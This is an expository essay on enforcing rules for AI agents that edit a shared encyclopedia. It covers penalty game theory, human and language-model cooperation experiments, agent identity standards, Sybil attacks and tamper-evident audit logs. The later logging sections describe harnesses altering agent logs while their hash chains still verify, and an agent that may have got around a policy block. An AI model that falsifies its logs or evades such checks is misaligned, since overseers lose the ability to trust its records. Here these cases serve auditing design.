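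False alarms do extra damage in the repeated game. If each round of honest cooperation triggers punishment with probability *q*, the detection rate *p* must be at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ* + 2*q*. At *δ* = 0.8, a false alarm rate of 5% raises the necessary detection rate from 25% to 35%. The false alarm rate counts twice because false alarms narrow the difference in risk between cheating and complying, and also shorten the cooperation that a cheater would lose. Grim trigger ends cooperation permanently after a single mistaken accusation, which is a good reason for real systems to be more forgiving.

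Even when the condition holds, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who expects the other to defect in every round gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, however good the detection is. A fixed penalty that satisfies the one-off condition is more robust because it makes compliance the better choice whatever the others do, provided *g* is the most a violator could gain.

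### How people use penalties

Experiments with people show that penalties can sustain cooperation but can also cost more than they bring in. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, questioned the assumption that people facing strong temptation can't make credible commitments unless an outside authority enforces them. Ostrom (2002) surveys this line of experiments and its results in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*.

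Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a shared resource and an alternative with a fixed return. A group earned the most when its members put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Standard theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 64, which yields 39% of the best possible return. When each person had 25 tokens a round and nobody could communicate, groups averaged only 21%.

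Other groups could talk face to face, pay a fee to fine another member, or both. In the games with fines, everyone could see each member's investment, listed by computer number, so monitoring was free and exact. The table shows the average return as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
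| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines imposed by the experimenters, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion improved people's use of the resource, but people fined each other so much that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines. Groups that had talked and voted for fines spent very little on them, and members broke their agreements only 4% of the time, compared with 25% after a single discussion without fines. This comparison probably slightly overstates the benefit of voting, since groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

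Discussion did more than help people work out the best strategy. Ostrom cites an experiment by Moir in which simply telling participants the best joint strategy changed their behaviour for only one round. An encyclopedia that publishes its rules without involving its editors may be relying on the least important part of communication.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) asked whether people would pay to punish free riders even when they had nothing to gain. Students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, the same rate as in the encyclopedia example. The 112 participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group for each set of ten rounds, while the others changed groups every round.

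In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's income for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points for the same person cost 30. Selfish players would never pay to punish, so free riders would have nothing to fear and nobody would contribute.

When players could punish each other, average contributions rose from 7.5 tokens to 17.0 in the stable groups and from 3.7 to 11.5 in the changing ones. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of people in stable groups contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In stable groups, 89% of those punished for contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next round.

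The punishments were often heavier than deterrence required. When the other three members contribute everything, a free rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing everything too, and three punishment points reduce the 44 to 30.8. Three members could therefore make free riding unprofitable by spending 1 token each. In stable groups, people who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average.

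In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Stable groups were doing better with punishment by the fourth round and earned about 20% more in the last. Changing groups took nine rounds to do better and earned about 10% more in the last. An encyclopedia that introduces penalties should therefore expect some early losses, and a trial that ends after a few weeks could make a useful system look like a failure.

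Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which nobody met the same person twice under the same conditions, and people still punished free riders in much the same way. Hope of influencing later rounds therefore doesn't explain the punishment. Fehr and Gächter attribute it to anger. In a separate questionnaire, 33 people imagined meeting someone who had contributed 2 when the others gave 14 to 18, and their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

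Two features of these experiments make enforcement look easier than it would be in an encyclopedia. Players could see everyone's contributions without effort, whereas volunteers have to open sources and read them. Ostrom points to game-theoretic work on irrigation systems in which cheating stays limited only if monitors gain enough from catching cheats to make looking worth the effort. The players were also people, who will pay to punish a stranger out of anger. Operators can't assume that an agent told to maximise its own results will do the same.

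### How language models respond to the same incentives

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate when the rules of a game give them a selfish reason to do so. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. In the prompts, they told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that it couldn't recognise a famous game by name.

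The models played four social dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and a three-player public goods game in which each unit contributed returned half a unit to every player. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers chose prices from 2 to 5, and each did best by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decided whether to entrust more money to another, who decided at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

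Each game was played in a plain, one-round version and in versions with an added mechanism. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps a player tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

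The mediator was a simple program with a publicly known plan, and players could let it decide for them. A well-designed mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate to it, and defects on behalf of those who delegated if anyone doesn't. Delegating is safer than cooperating directly because a player who refuses to delegate can't exploit those who do.

A contract set payments between players based on their actions and took effect only if everyone signed. For example, if anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends with 1 instead of 3 and the other player with 2 instead of 0. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

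Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Mediators and contracts can sustain the payoffs of any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller reputation system can do the same if another round is likely enough. These equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning players would still find it worthwhile to carry out their threats if someone cheated. For the simpler reputation system, and for the three-round histories in the experiment, the proof establishes only an ordinary equilibrium, in which the threats might not be credible.

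The models made more than 50,000 decisions across all possible match-ups. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods column uses the same scale for average payoffs in that game, which is the one most like an encyclopedia. The last column shows what happens when better-performing models gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game only | All four games, after replacement |
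|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 10% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | 17% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The newer models tended to defect in one-round games whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it cooperated much less in the public goods game. People usually start more generously. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments without punishment in which people initially contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens, although by the last round 73% gave nothing. A community of human editors therefore starts with some goodwill that its rules can protect.

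### Why an available equilibrium wasn't enough

Every player in these games saw its partner's recent actions without error, so *p* was effectively 1 and *q* was 0. At that level of detection, the repeated prisoner's dilemma needs a continuation probability of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation, and the experiment used 0.8. The models still missed about 40% of the possible gain under repetition and more than two-thirds under reputation, a gap that better detection couldn't have closed.

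This is partly because universal defection remained an equilibrium and many models started by defecting. In the first round under reputation, the models other than Gemini withheld their contributions in the public goods game, or undercut in the traveler's dilemma, between 50% and 100% of the time. New partners then saw those defections on the record and defected too.

The models also used the records badly. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so players had no reason to build a good reputation. The models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations. The fuller record, which in theory makes punishment more credible, led to slightly less cooperation in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories poorly.

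The models also did not respond to the chance of another round as the formula assumes. When Tewolde and colleagues varied that chance between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under repetition barely changed. Under the simpler reputation system, cooperation fell as the chance rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The condition *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*) therefore shows when cooperation would be in an agent's interest, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular agent will cooperate.

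Contracts avoid most of these problems. Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent doesn't need to guess what the others will do or interpret their history. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. Mediators are nearly as effective, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't consistently delegate to the winning mediator. Some of GPT-4o's choices were plainly mistakes, such as when it recognised that one action was best but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

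The results were more encouraging when better-performing models could replace others. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of each model that was earning more than the others against the current mix. This imitates operators who switch to whichever model performs best. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, models that cooperated reliably with each other earned more and took over, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%.

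This process is a calculation from payoffs the models had already earned, with only three runs of each match-up. The models did not learn during it, and no new model could enter to exploit the cooperative population. The calculation also assumes that operators notice which models do better and switch to them. Changing partners made the calculation impossible for reputation, the weakest mechanism, so there is no evidence that it would improve in the same way. This matters for the encyclopedia, where participants mostly meet strangers and judge them by their records.

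One weakness of contracts is that agents can sign bad ones. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages are very uncertain, but they suggest that a contract can raise the group's total while moving much of it from one member to another. The encyclopedia could reduce this risk by offering a standard contract. However, the experiment tested only contracts that the models had written and voted for, and Ostrom's results suggest that having a say in the contract matters.

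In practice, such a contract could be a deposit that an operator forfeits when a checker finds that a source doesn't support its agent's edit. The experiment's software knew every action and collected every payment, but the encyclopedia's checkers would miss some violations and penalise some compliant edits, so the one-off condition applies again. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1, so any certain payment above 1 deters it. With the earlier rates of 20% and 5%, the payment has to be at least 6.7, and operators would have to agree in advance to a deposit that they could lose even if their agents complied.

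## Establishing who is acting and for whom

A deposit deters an operator only if the encyclopedia's administrators know whose deposit to keep. Blocking has a similar weakness, because the hotel company's agent can return under a new account. Before penalising anyone, the administrators have to answer up to four questions that people often group together as "identity".

| Question | Why enforcement needs the answer | Possible evidence |
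|---|---|---|
| Is this software or a person? | Some rules, such as disclosure, apply only to agents | A declaration, a detector, or proof of personhood |
| Which agent is it? | Blocks and past conduct have to follow the same agent | A cryptographic signature |
| Who operates it? | A penalty has to reach someone who minds it | Registration of the operator |
| What did the operator's client permit? | The client may have asked for the act, or the agent may have exceeded its instructions | A signed permission with limits |

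The university library runs its agent for itself, so it is both operator and client. If the hotel company hires an agent service, the service is the operator and the company is the client.

Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that knowing which software is making a request hardly helps a service decide whether to allow it. Conversely, an agent can prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it. Some rules need only one answer. In April 2026, a community group at W3C, the web standards body, banned bots from its mailing list, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). To apply that ban, moderators only need to know whether a poster is software or a person, but this is the hardest question to answer when the software doesn't cooperate.

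### The price of a new name

A participant who can return under a new name never loses more than the cost of replacing the old one. With the earlier true and false positive rates of 20% and 5%, deterring a violation that gains 10 takes a penalty of about 67. But if a new account costs only 5 to set up, operators will replace the old one rather than accept that penalty, so they lose only 5 and the violation is still profitable.

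Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when people can change their names freely. In their model, each member of a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner every round. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and their partner loses 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record attached to each name, and players occasionally defect by mistake.

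If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the norm in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer whom others trust. The whole population could deter this by playing grim trigger, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation permanently.

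A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate when they meet established players, who sometimes defect in return. A good record is then worth keeping, because anyone who discards it has to pay the dues again. The average payoff per round is

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

With 10% turnover, the average payoff is about 0.947. Established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them, and each newcomer loses about 0.53 over an average stay of ten rounds. With 20% turnover, the average payoff falls to 0.889. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large, mistakes are rare and turnover is below 30%. Some mistreatment of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as players can get new names for free.

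The encyclopedia could charge an entry fee of about 67 instead. If the history teacher expects 40 worth of satisfaction from editing, she won't join. If every edit went through the earlier two-reader check, with its rates of 64% and 4%, a fee of about 17 would be enough. The teacher might then join, but volunteers would have to check four times as many edits, some of them twice.

Fees also affect rich and poor participants differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once brings an extra 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter wealthy players. That is far more than the 10 a poor player expects to earn in total. A refundable deposit is easier on honest participants who can afford it, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

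A probation period is another way to make new names harder to establish. According to the theory, probation that benefits existing members, such as having newcomers repair dead links, is better than rules that only restrict newcomers. However, an agent can repair links all night at little cost, so chores would mostly burden people. A waiting period is harder for an agent to shorten, but its operator can open accounts months in advance.

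### One party with many names

When names are easy to create, one party can also use many of them at once, which is called a Sybil attack. The hotel company could undermine the encyclopedia's two-reader check by controlling both readers, or any vote on the citation policy by controlling fifty voters.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many without a central authority. The only direct way for two strangers to prove remotely that they are distinct is to do something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in a limited time. But an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve a thousand puzzles in that time and pass as a thousand participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of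 identities.

Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system admits anyone whom three members vouch for. An attacker with four times the minimum resources can create three identities, which can then vouch for as many others as the attacker likes. If members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even an attacker with the minimum resources can obtain 100 identities by approaching 300 honest members in groups of three.

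The encyclopedia has an advantage over the decentralised networks that Douceur studied, because an organisation runs it and can issue accounts. But the organisation must still ensure that each party gets only one account, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing so. An operator can also have good reasons to run several agents. The encyclopedia should therefore count operators instead of agents wherever independence matters, and require its two readers to come from different operators.

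### A signed request, step by step

The most developed way to recognise a particular agent is Web Bot Auth, a protocol that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. For the university library's agent, it would work like this:

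1. The library creates a private key, which its agent keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the agent's signatures. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. When the agent sends a request, it signs a few details with the private key. These include the site it is contacting, the location of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
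3. The encyclopedia downloads the public key from that location and checks the signature. It saves a copy of the key for later requests.
4. To change keys, the library publishes the new one beside the old one and later removes the old one. The encyclopedia still recognises the agent because its identifier is the web address, not the key.
5. If someone steals the private key, the library removes the matching public key. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately, so the encyclopedia may keep accepting it until its saved copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

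The library doesn't have to register with the encyclopedia beforehand, although a site can require that. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

A check has three possible outcomes: verified, invalid and unverified. A request is unverified if, for example, the library's server is down and the encyclopedia has no saved key. The failure doesn't show that the agent is malicious or that the request is trustworthy, so Meunier and Major recommend handling the request through the site's existing checks on bots.

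Editing requires a stricter signature than reading. The minimum signature doesn't cover the page an agent wants to change or the text it submits. Anyone who captures such a signature can reuse it on the same site, with different text, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The encyclopedia should also require the agent to sign the page's address and a digest of the text, a short code that changes if the text does. Then nobody could attach the library's signature to a different paragraph.

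A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those details. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature protects the library from impersonators, but the hotel company can still discard a bad record by abandoning its agent's address and setting up another. To make the address harder to replace, the encyclopedia would have to tie it to a deposit or a registered operator.

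### Permissions and shared agents

Web Bot Auth leaves out delegation, the permission a client gives an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes checks that combine delegation with identity. Before carrying out a consequential request, a service checks the operator's signature. It then checks that the client's permission covers this exact action and has not been cancelled. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the client a receipt, so the client can challenge what the agent did.

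Suppose the hotel company allows its hired agent to correct opening hours on its resorts' pages until 31 December. If the agent tries to delete the paragraph about the sewage spill, the request fails the permission check. If the company had instead permitted any edit to those pages, the deletion would pass that check but still break the encyclopedia's rule on declaring an interest. A client's permission limits what an agent may do for the client, but can't override the encyclopedia's rules.

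The check also helps identify what went wrong. A deletion outside the permission suggests that the agent malfunctioned or that someone hijacked it, while one inside the permission suggests that the hotel company was responsible. But the company can write a broad permission and give the specific instruction privately, so the record won't always show who wanted the deletion.

Much of the existing technology for permissions comes from OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password. Agents complicate this because they can create subagents. If the hotel company's agent hands part of its task to another agent, the encyclopedia's operators may need to know whether the permission extends to the second agent and whether the chain of permissions can be cancelled.

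A shared agent creates a different problem because requests from thousands of customers may all carry the same service's signature. Blocking the service to penalize the hotel company would then block everyone else too. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one abusive account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This makes penalties much more precise, but the hotel company could open another account with the service. How easily it can get a new identity now depends on how carefully the service vets its customers.

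Reliable agent IDs, which the Cooperative AI Foundation has suggested, could also carry some of this information. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that it should be possible to find out which agent is acting, who authorised it, what it may do and for how long. They want that authority to be revocable and clearly traceable to the person or organisation that granted it. They worry that in a long chain of agents and platforms, every step could be technically attributable while nobody is accountable in practice.

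### Proving personhood without a name

Friedman and Resnick also proposed a way to make names hard to replace without revealing who holds them. An issuer would give each person a single identifier for each community, such as one for the encyclopedia and another for a health forum. Proofs of this kind are now often called personhood credentials.

The history teacher would create a new pair of keys to serve as her pseudonym. She would disguise the public key mathematically and send it to the issuer with proof of her real identity. The issuer would check that she had no earlier identifier for the encyclopedia and sign the disguised key without seeing the original. She could then remove the disguise and keep the signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside.

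The encyclopedia can confirm that the issuer signed the pseudonym, but even the issuer can't tell whose it is. The teacher should wait a random time before using it, because if it appeared right after her request, the issuer could guess that it was hers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, these identifiers restore almost full cooperation. Players distrust anyone without one, and newcomers who have one don't need to pay dues or fees.

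Issuers would still have to establish that each applicant is a different person. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee gets one pseudonym. These avoid a central file of identity documents but would be inconvenient for an encyclopedia with contributors in every country.

A personhood credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the person is the one using it. Its owner can hand it to an agent, and a determined operator can borrow credentials from relatives or buy them from strangers. Credentials can still limit the number of accounts. For example, the encyclopedia could let each credential support one personal account and two agents. But wrongly blocking someone becomes more serious, because that person can't start again with a new account. A community that uses these credentials therefore needs a good appeals process and a way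 for blocks to expire.

Similar techniques can protect an operator's privacy. The anonymous credentials in the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) let a site verify that a bot belongs to an approved group without learning which bot it is. This makes it harder to act against one misbehaving member, because the site can't tell members apart. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes a related "rate limit trilemma", in which a system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Friedman and Resnick's scheme gives up decentralisation, which fits with Douceur's result.

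### Standards and adoption in late 2026

When the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, the work on signatures was further along than the work on delegation, but neither had produced a finished standard for agents. The Web Bot Auth group had adopted its draft on 1 September. *Web Bot Auth*, the IETF proposal to form the group, had excluded most uses involving agents because they were more uncertain and complex.

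Delegation was less settled. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) describes two competing proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has gone to another standards body, the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to an IETF group that works on identifying software across different systems. The OAuth group was reconsidering some old assumptions, but Flanagan (2026) stresses in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there doesn't make it a standard.

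Companies began signing their agents' requests before the standards were finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents in remote browsers both sign their requests. Google signs only some requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

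Traffic figures suggest that signatures would miss many agents. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites June 2026 data from the security company HUMAN. Comet and Atlas, two browsers with built-in agents that people run on their own computers, generated 64% of the agent traffic HUMAN measured. ChatGPT Agent, which does sign, generated 7%. The figures cover only the agents that HUMAN could recognise on its own network.

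Operators also have little to lose by staying anonymous. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Sites could give honest operators a stronger reason to sign by offering signed agents a benefit, such as a higher edit limit.

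### Agents that stay hidden

An agent that works inside a person's own browser may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the person. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted. If the history teacher asks her browser's agent to rewrite an article, the encyclopedia may be unable to distinguish the agent's edit from one she made herself.

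Detection can help. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for example, presents a framework for attributing web agents by their technical and behavioural fingerprints. But even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the teacher had asked for the edit. Requiring every editor to prove that no software was involved would also be intrusive and could exclude people who rely on agents because of a disability.

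The practical answer is to make account holders responsible for whatever happens in their sessions, as Wikipedia does for bot operators. This gives the teacher a reason to read what her agent writes before the agent publishes it, though it doesn't reveal which edits came from agents.

### Privacy and the power of gatekeepers

Identifying agents can expose the people behind them. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received all those instructions would learn far more than it needs to sell a ticket. If several services saw the same identifier, they could also work out what the person was doing elsewhere.

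Anonymity is useful for software too. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that journalists, researchers and archives depend on automated access to public pages. Noble (2026), writing for the EFF, accepts that news publishers have legitimate concerns about strain on their sites and lost revenue, but argues that laws against anonymous crawling would threaten privacy and valuable research. For instance, a watchdog investigating whether a website discriminates may learn little if the site can recognise its crawler.

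Good design can answer some of these objections. Meunier and Major recommend that keys represent a company or a role, not an individual. A shared agent could give each site a different identifier for the same customer, so that sites couldn't link their records. The encyclopedia can also allow anonymous reading and ask only editors to identify themselves, since readers can't damage an article. In *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, Mozilla announces a joint effort with Cloudflare and other browser makers to limit abuse while keeping the web anonymous by default.

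Whoever decides which credentials count gains power over everyone else. To join Cloudflare's list of trusted bots or agents, operators have to apply, follow its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if their traffic goes quiet, according to Agent Community. A small archive might not meet a traffic threshold that a large company can meet easily. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in identifying crawlers, because it sells a service that lets websites charge them, which only works if the websites know who is crawling.

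The protocol doesn't require such a list, because the encyclopedia can download the library's key directly and decide for itself whom to trust. Personhood credentials are harder, because competing issuers would have to share records to avoid giving one person two identifiers. Friedman and Resnick accept that the issuer would be a monopoly, and suggest choosing it by public auction, fixing its prices by contract and auditing it regularly. The encyclopedia could also include its editors in that oversight, since the lasting commons Ostrom studied tended to have monitors who answered to the users.

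### Limits that apply to everyone

Even with perfect identification, checkers would still have to read the source to judge whether an edit to the encyclopedia is any good. As Cloudflare writes, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." The hotel company could sign every request, name itself as the client and still write misleading paragraphs. Identification is useful because it connects an act to a record of earlier conduct and to someone who can bear a penalty.

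For actions that could do serious harm, Loosemore recommends limits that work even when an agent provides no identification, such as caps, fresh confirmations and ways to undo the result. The encyclopedia could limit how many paragraphs any account may delete in a day, hold large changes to sensitive articles until a second editor approves them, and make every edit easy to reverse. These limits would apply whether the edit came from the hotel manager, a hired agent or a hijacked one.

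Such limits slow down honest contributors, and an attacker can get around a cap on each account by using many accounts, so the encyclopedia should also limit total deletions on each page. But limits also let the encyclopedia rely less on identity. If they cut a violator's maximum gain from 10 to 1, a new name has to cost only about 7 instead of 67 at the earlier error rates, and the history teacher can afford to join.

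## Recording conduct and checking it

Limits on each account reduce the damage a bad edit can do, but volunteers still have to find the edits that break the encyclopedia's rules. They need a record of what each participant did and a way to judge it without accusing too many honest people.

### What a log has to hold

A wiki's edit history already shows the account, the time, and the text before and after each change, which is enough to enforce a limit on editing speed. The log should also keep a copy of each cited passage so that reviewers can check whether sources support the text, because a web page an agent cited in March may have changed by May. To check whether an agent stayed within its client's permission, reviewers need a record of that permission in the log.

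Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Auditable Agents*. If a rule depends on a detail missing from the log, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many other events it contains. In one of their examples, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the log doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the block. The encyclopedia should likewise log the edits its software refuses. This needn't slow agents down much, because in tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

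The log should also record which version of a rule applied, because rules can change quickly. For example, English Wikipedia's guideline on language models changed its wording on permitted edits within a week in March 2026. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft framework for authorising agents, recommends judging compliance by comparing recorded behaviour with a versioned policy.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs. Each entry gives the agent's ID and software version, the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. To protect privacy, the format replaces an agent's inputs and outputs with hashes, which change whenever the data does. A checker with a copy of the text can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, but can't recover the text from the hash alone.

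### Making alterations visible

Hashes can also protect the log itself. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, computes the hash of entry *n* as

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *x*ₙ)

where *H* is the hash function and *x*ₙ is the content of the entry. The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented codes much shorter than real ones.

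| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library's agent changes a town's population to 8,142 | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | The hotel company's agent deletes the paragraph on the sewage spill | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | The history teacher restores the paragraph | 9c07 | d32e |

If someone later rewrites entry 2 to say that the hotel company's agent corrected some opening hours, the entry's hash changes to, say, 61b8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9c07. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Removing entry 2 or reordering the entries also creates a mismatch.

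A person who controls the whole log can get around this by rewriting entry 2 and recomputing every hash after it. They can also delete entry 3 without leaving a trace, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The encyclopedia can make both changes detectable by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party. If a university archive holds a note reading "3 entries, d32e", comparing the log with that note will reveal either change.

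Checking a long chain means recomputing all of it. A Merkle tree makes checking faster by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one "root" hash remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log takes three other hashes for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a log of a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Similar proofs can show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. The library could confirm that the log includes its agent's edits without downloading the encyclopedia's entire history.

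A permanent log can conflict with people's right to have their data erased. aiAuthZ handles this by storing sensitive content in encrypted form and building the chain from hashes of the content, so an administrator can later erase the encrypted text without breaking the chain.

### What a log can't show

A log can be false or incomplete even if nobody has altered it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that uses these techniques, explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

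In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write their logs. They made one harness leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. In one set of 28 runs without any interference, 19 logs from another harness, SWE-agent, left out actions that the model had requested.

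Dai and colleagues then kept a second log outside the harness's control. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. They compared the two logs using rules they had fixed before the runs, and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

The encyclopedia already has such a second log for edits. Its own server records every change, so the hotel company's agent can't leave one out. But the server records only what reaches it, not whether the agent opened the source, what the hotel manager asked for, or whether two agents agreed elsewhere to approve each other's work. An accurate record of an edit also doesn't show that the edit is true.

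These gaps make a claim of good conduct easier to disprove than to support, as Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose the hotel company claims that a person approved every edit its agent made in March. One edit without an approval disproves the claim, provided the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim takes evidence that covers every edit, with an approval for each. Zhao and colleagues prove that records written only by the agent's side can't provide this support, even if they are signed and hash-chained. If part of the approval log is missing, the right verdict may be that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. A checker who treats every gap as a violation could punish an operator for a lost file.

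### Ways of checking an edit

Whoever runs the encyclopedia has to decide which edits to check, when to check them and who or what should judge them. The table compares five common methods, which can be combined.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Readers never see the violations it catches | It delays honest edits too | Medical articles, new agents |
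| Random sampling | Participants can't predict which edits will get a check | It misses most violations if the sample is small | Agents with a long, clean record |
| Automated classifier | It is cheap enough to run on every edit | It may recognise a style of writing but not an unsupported claim | A first filter |
| Language-model verifier | It can compare a sentence with its source | It can misread the source or invent evidence | Choosing edits for people to review |
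| Human review | People can weigh context and hear an explanation | It is slow, and people make mistakes too | Penalties and disputes |

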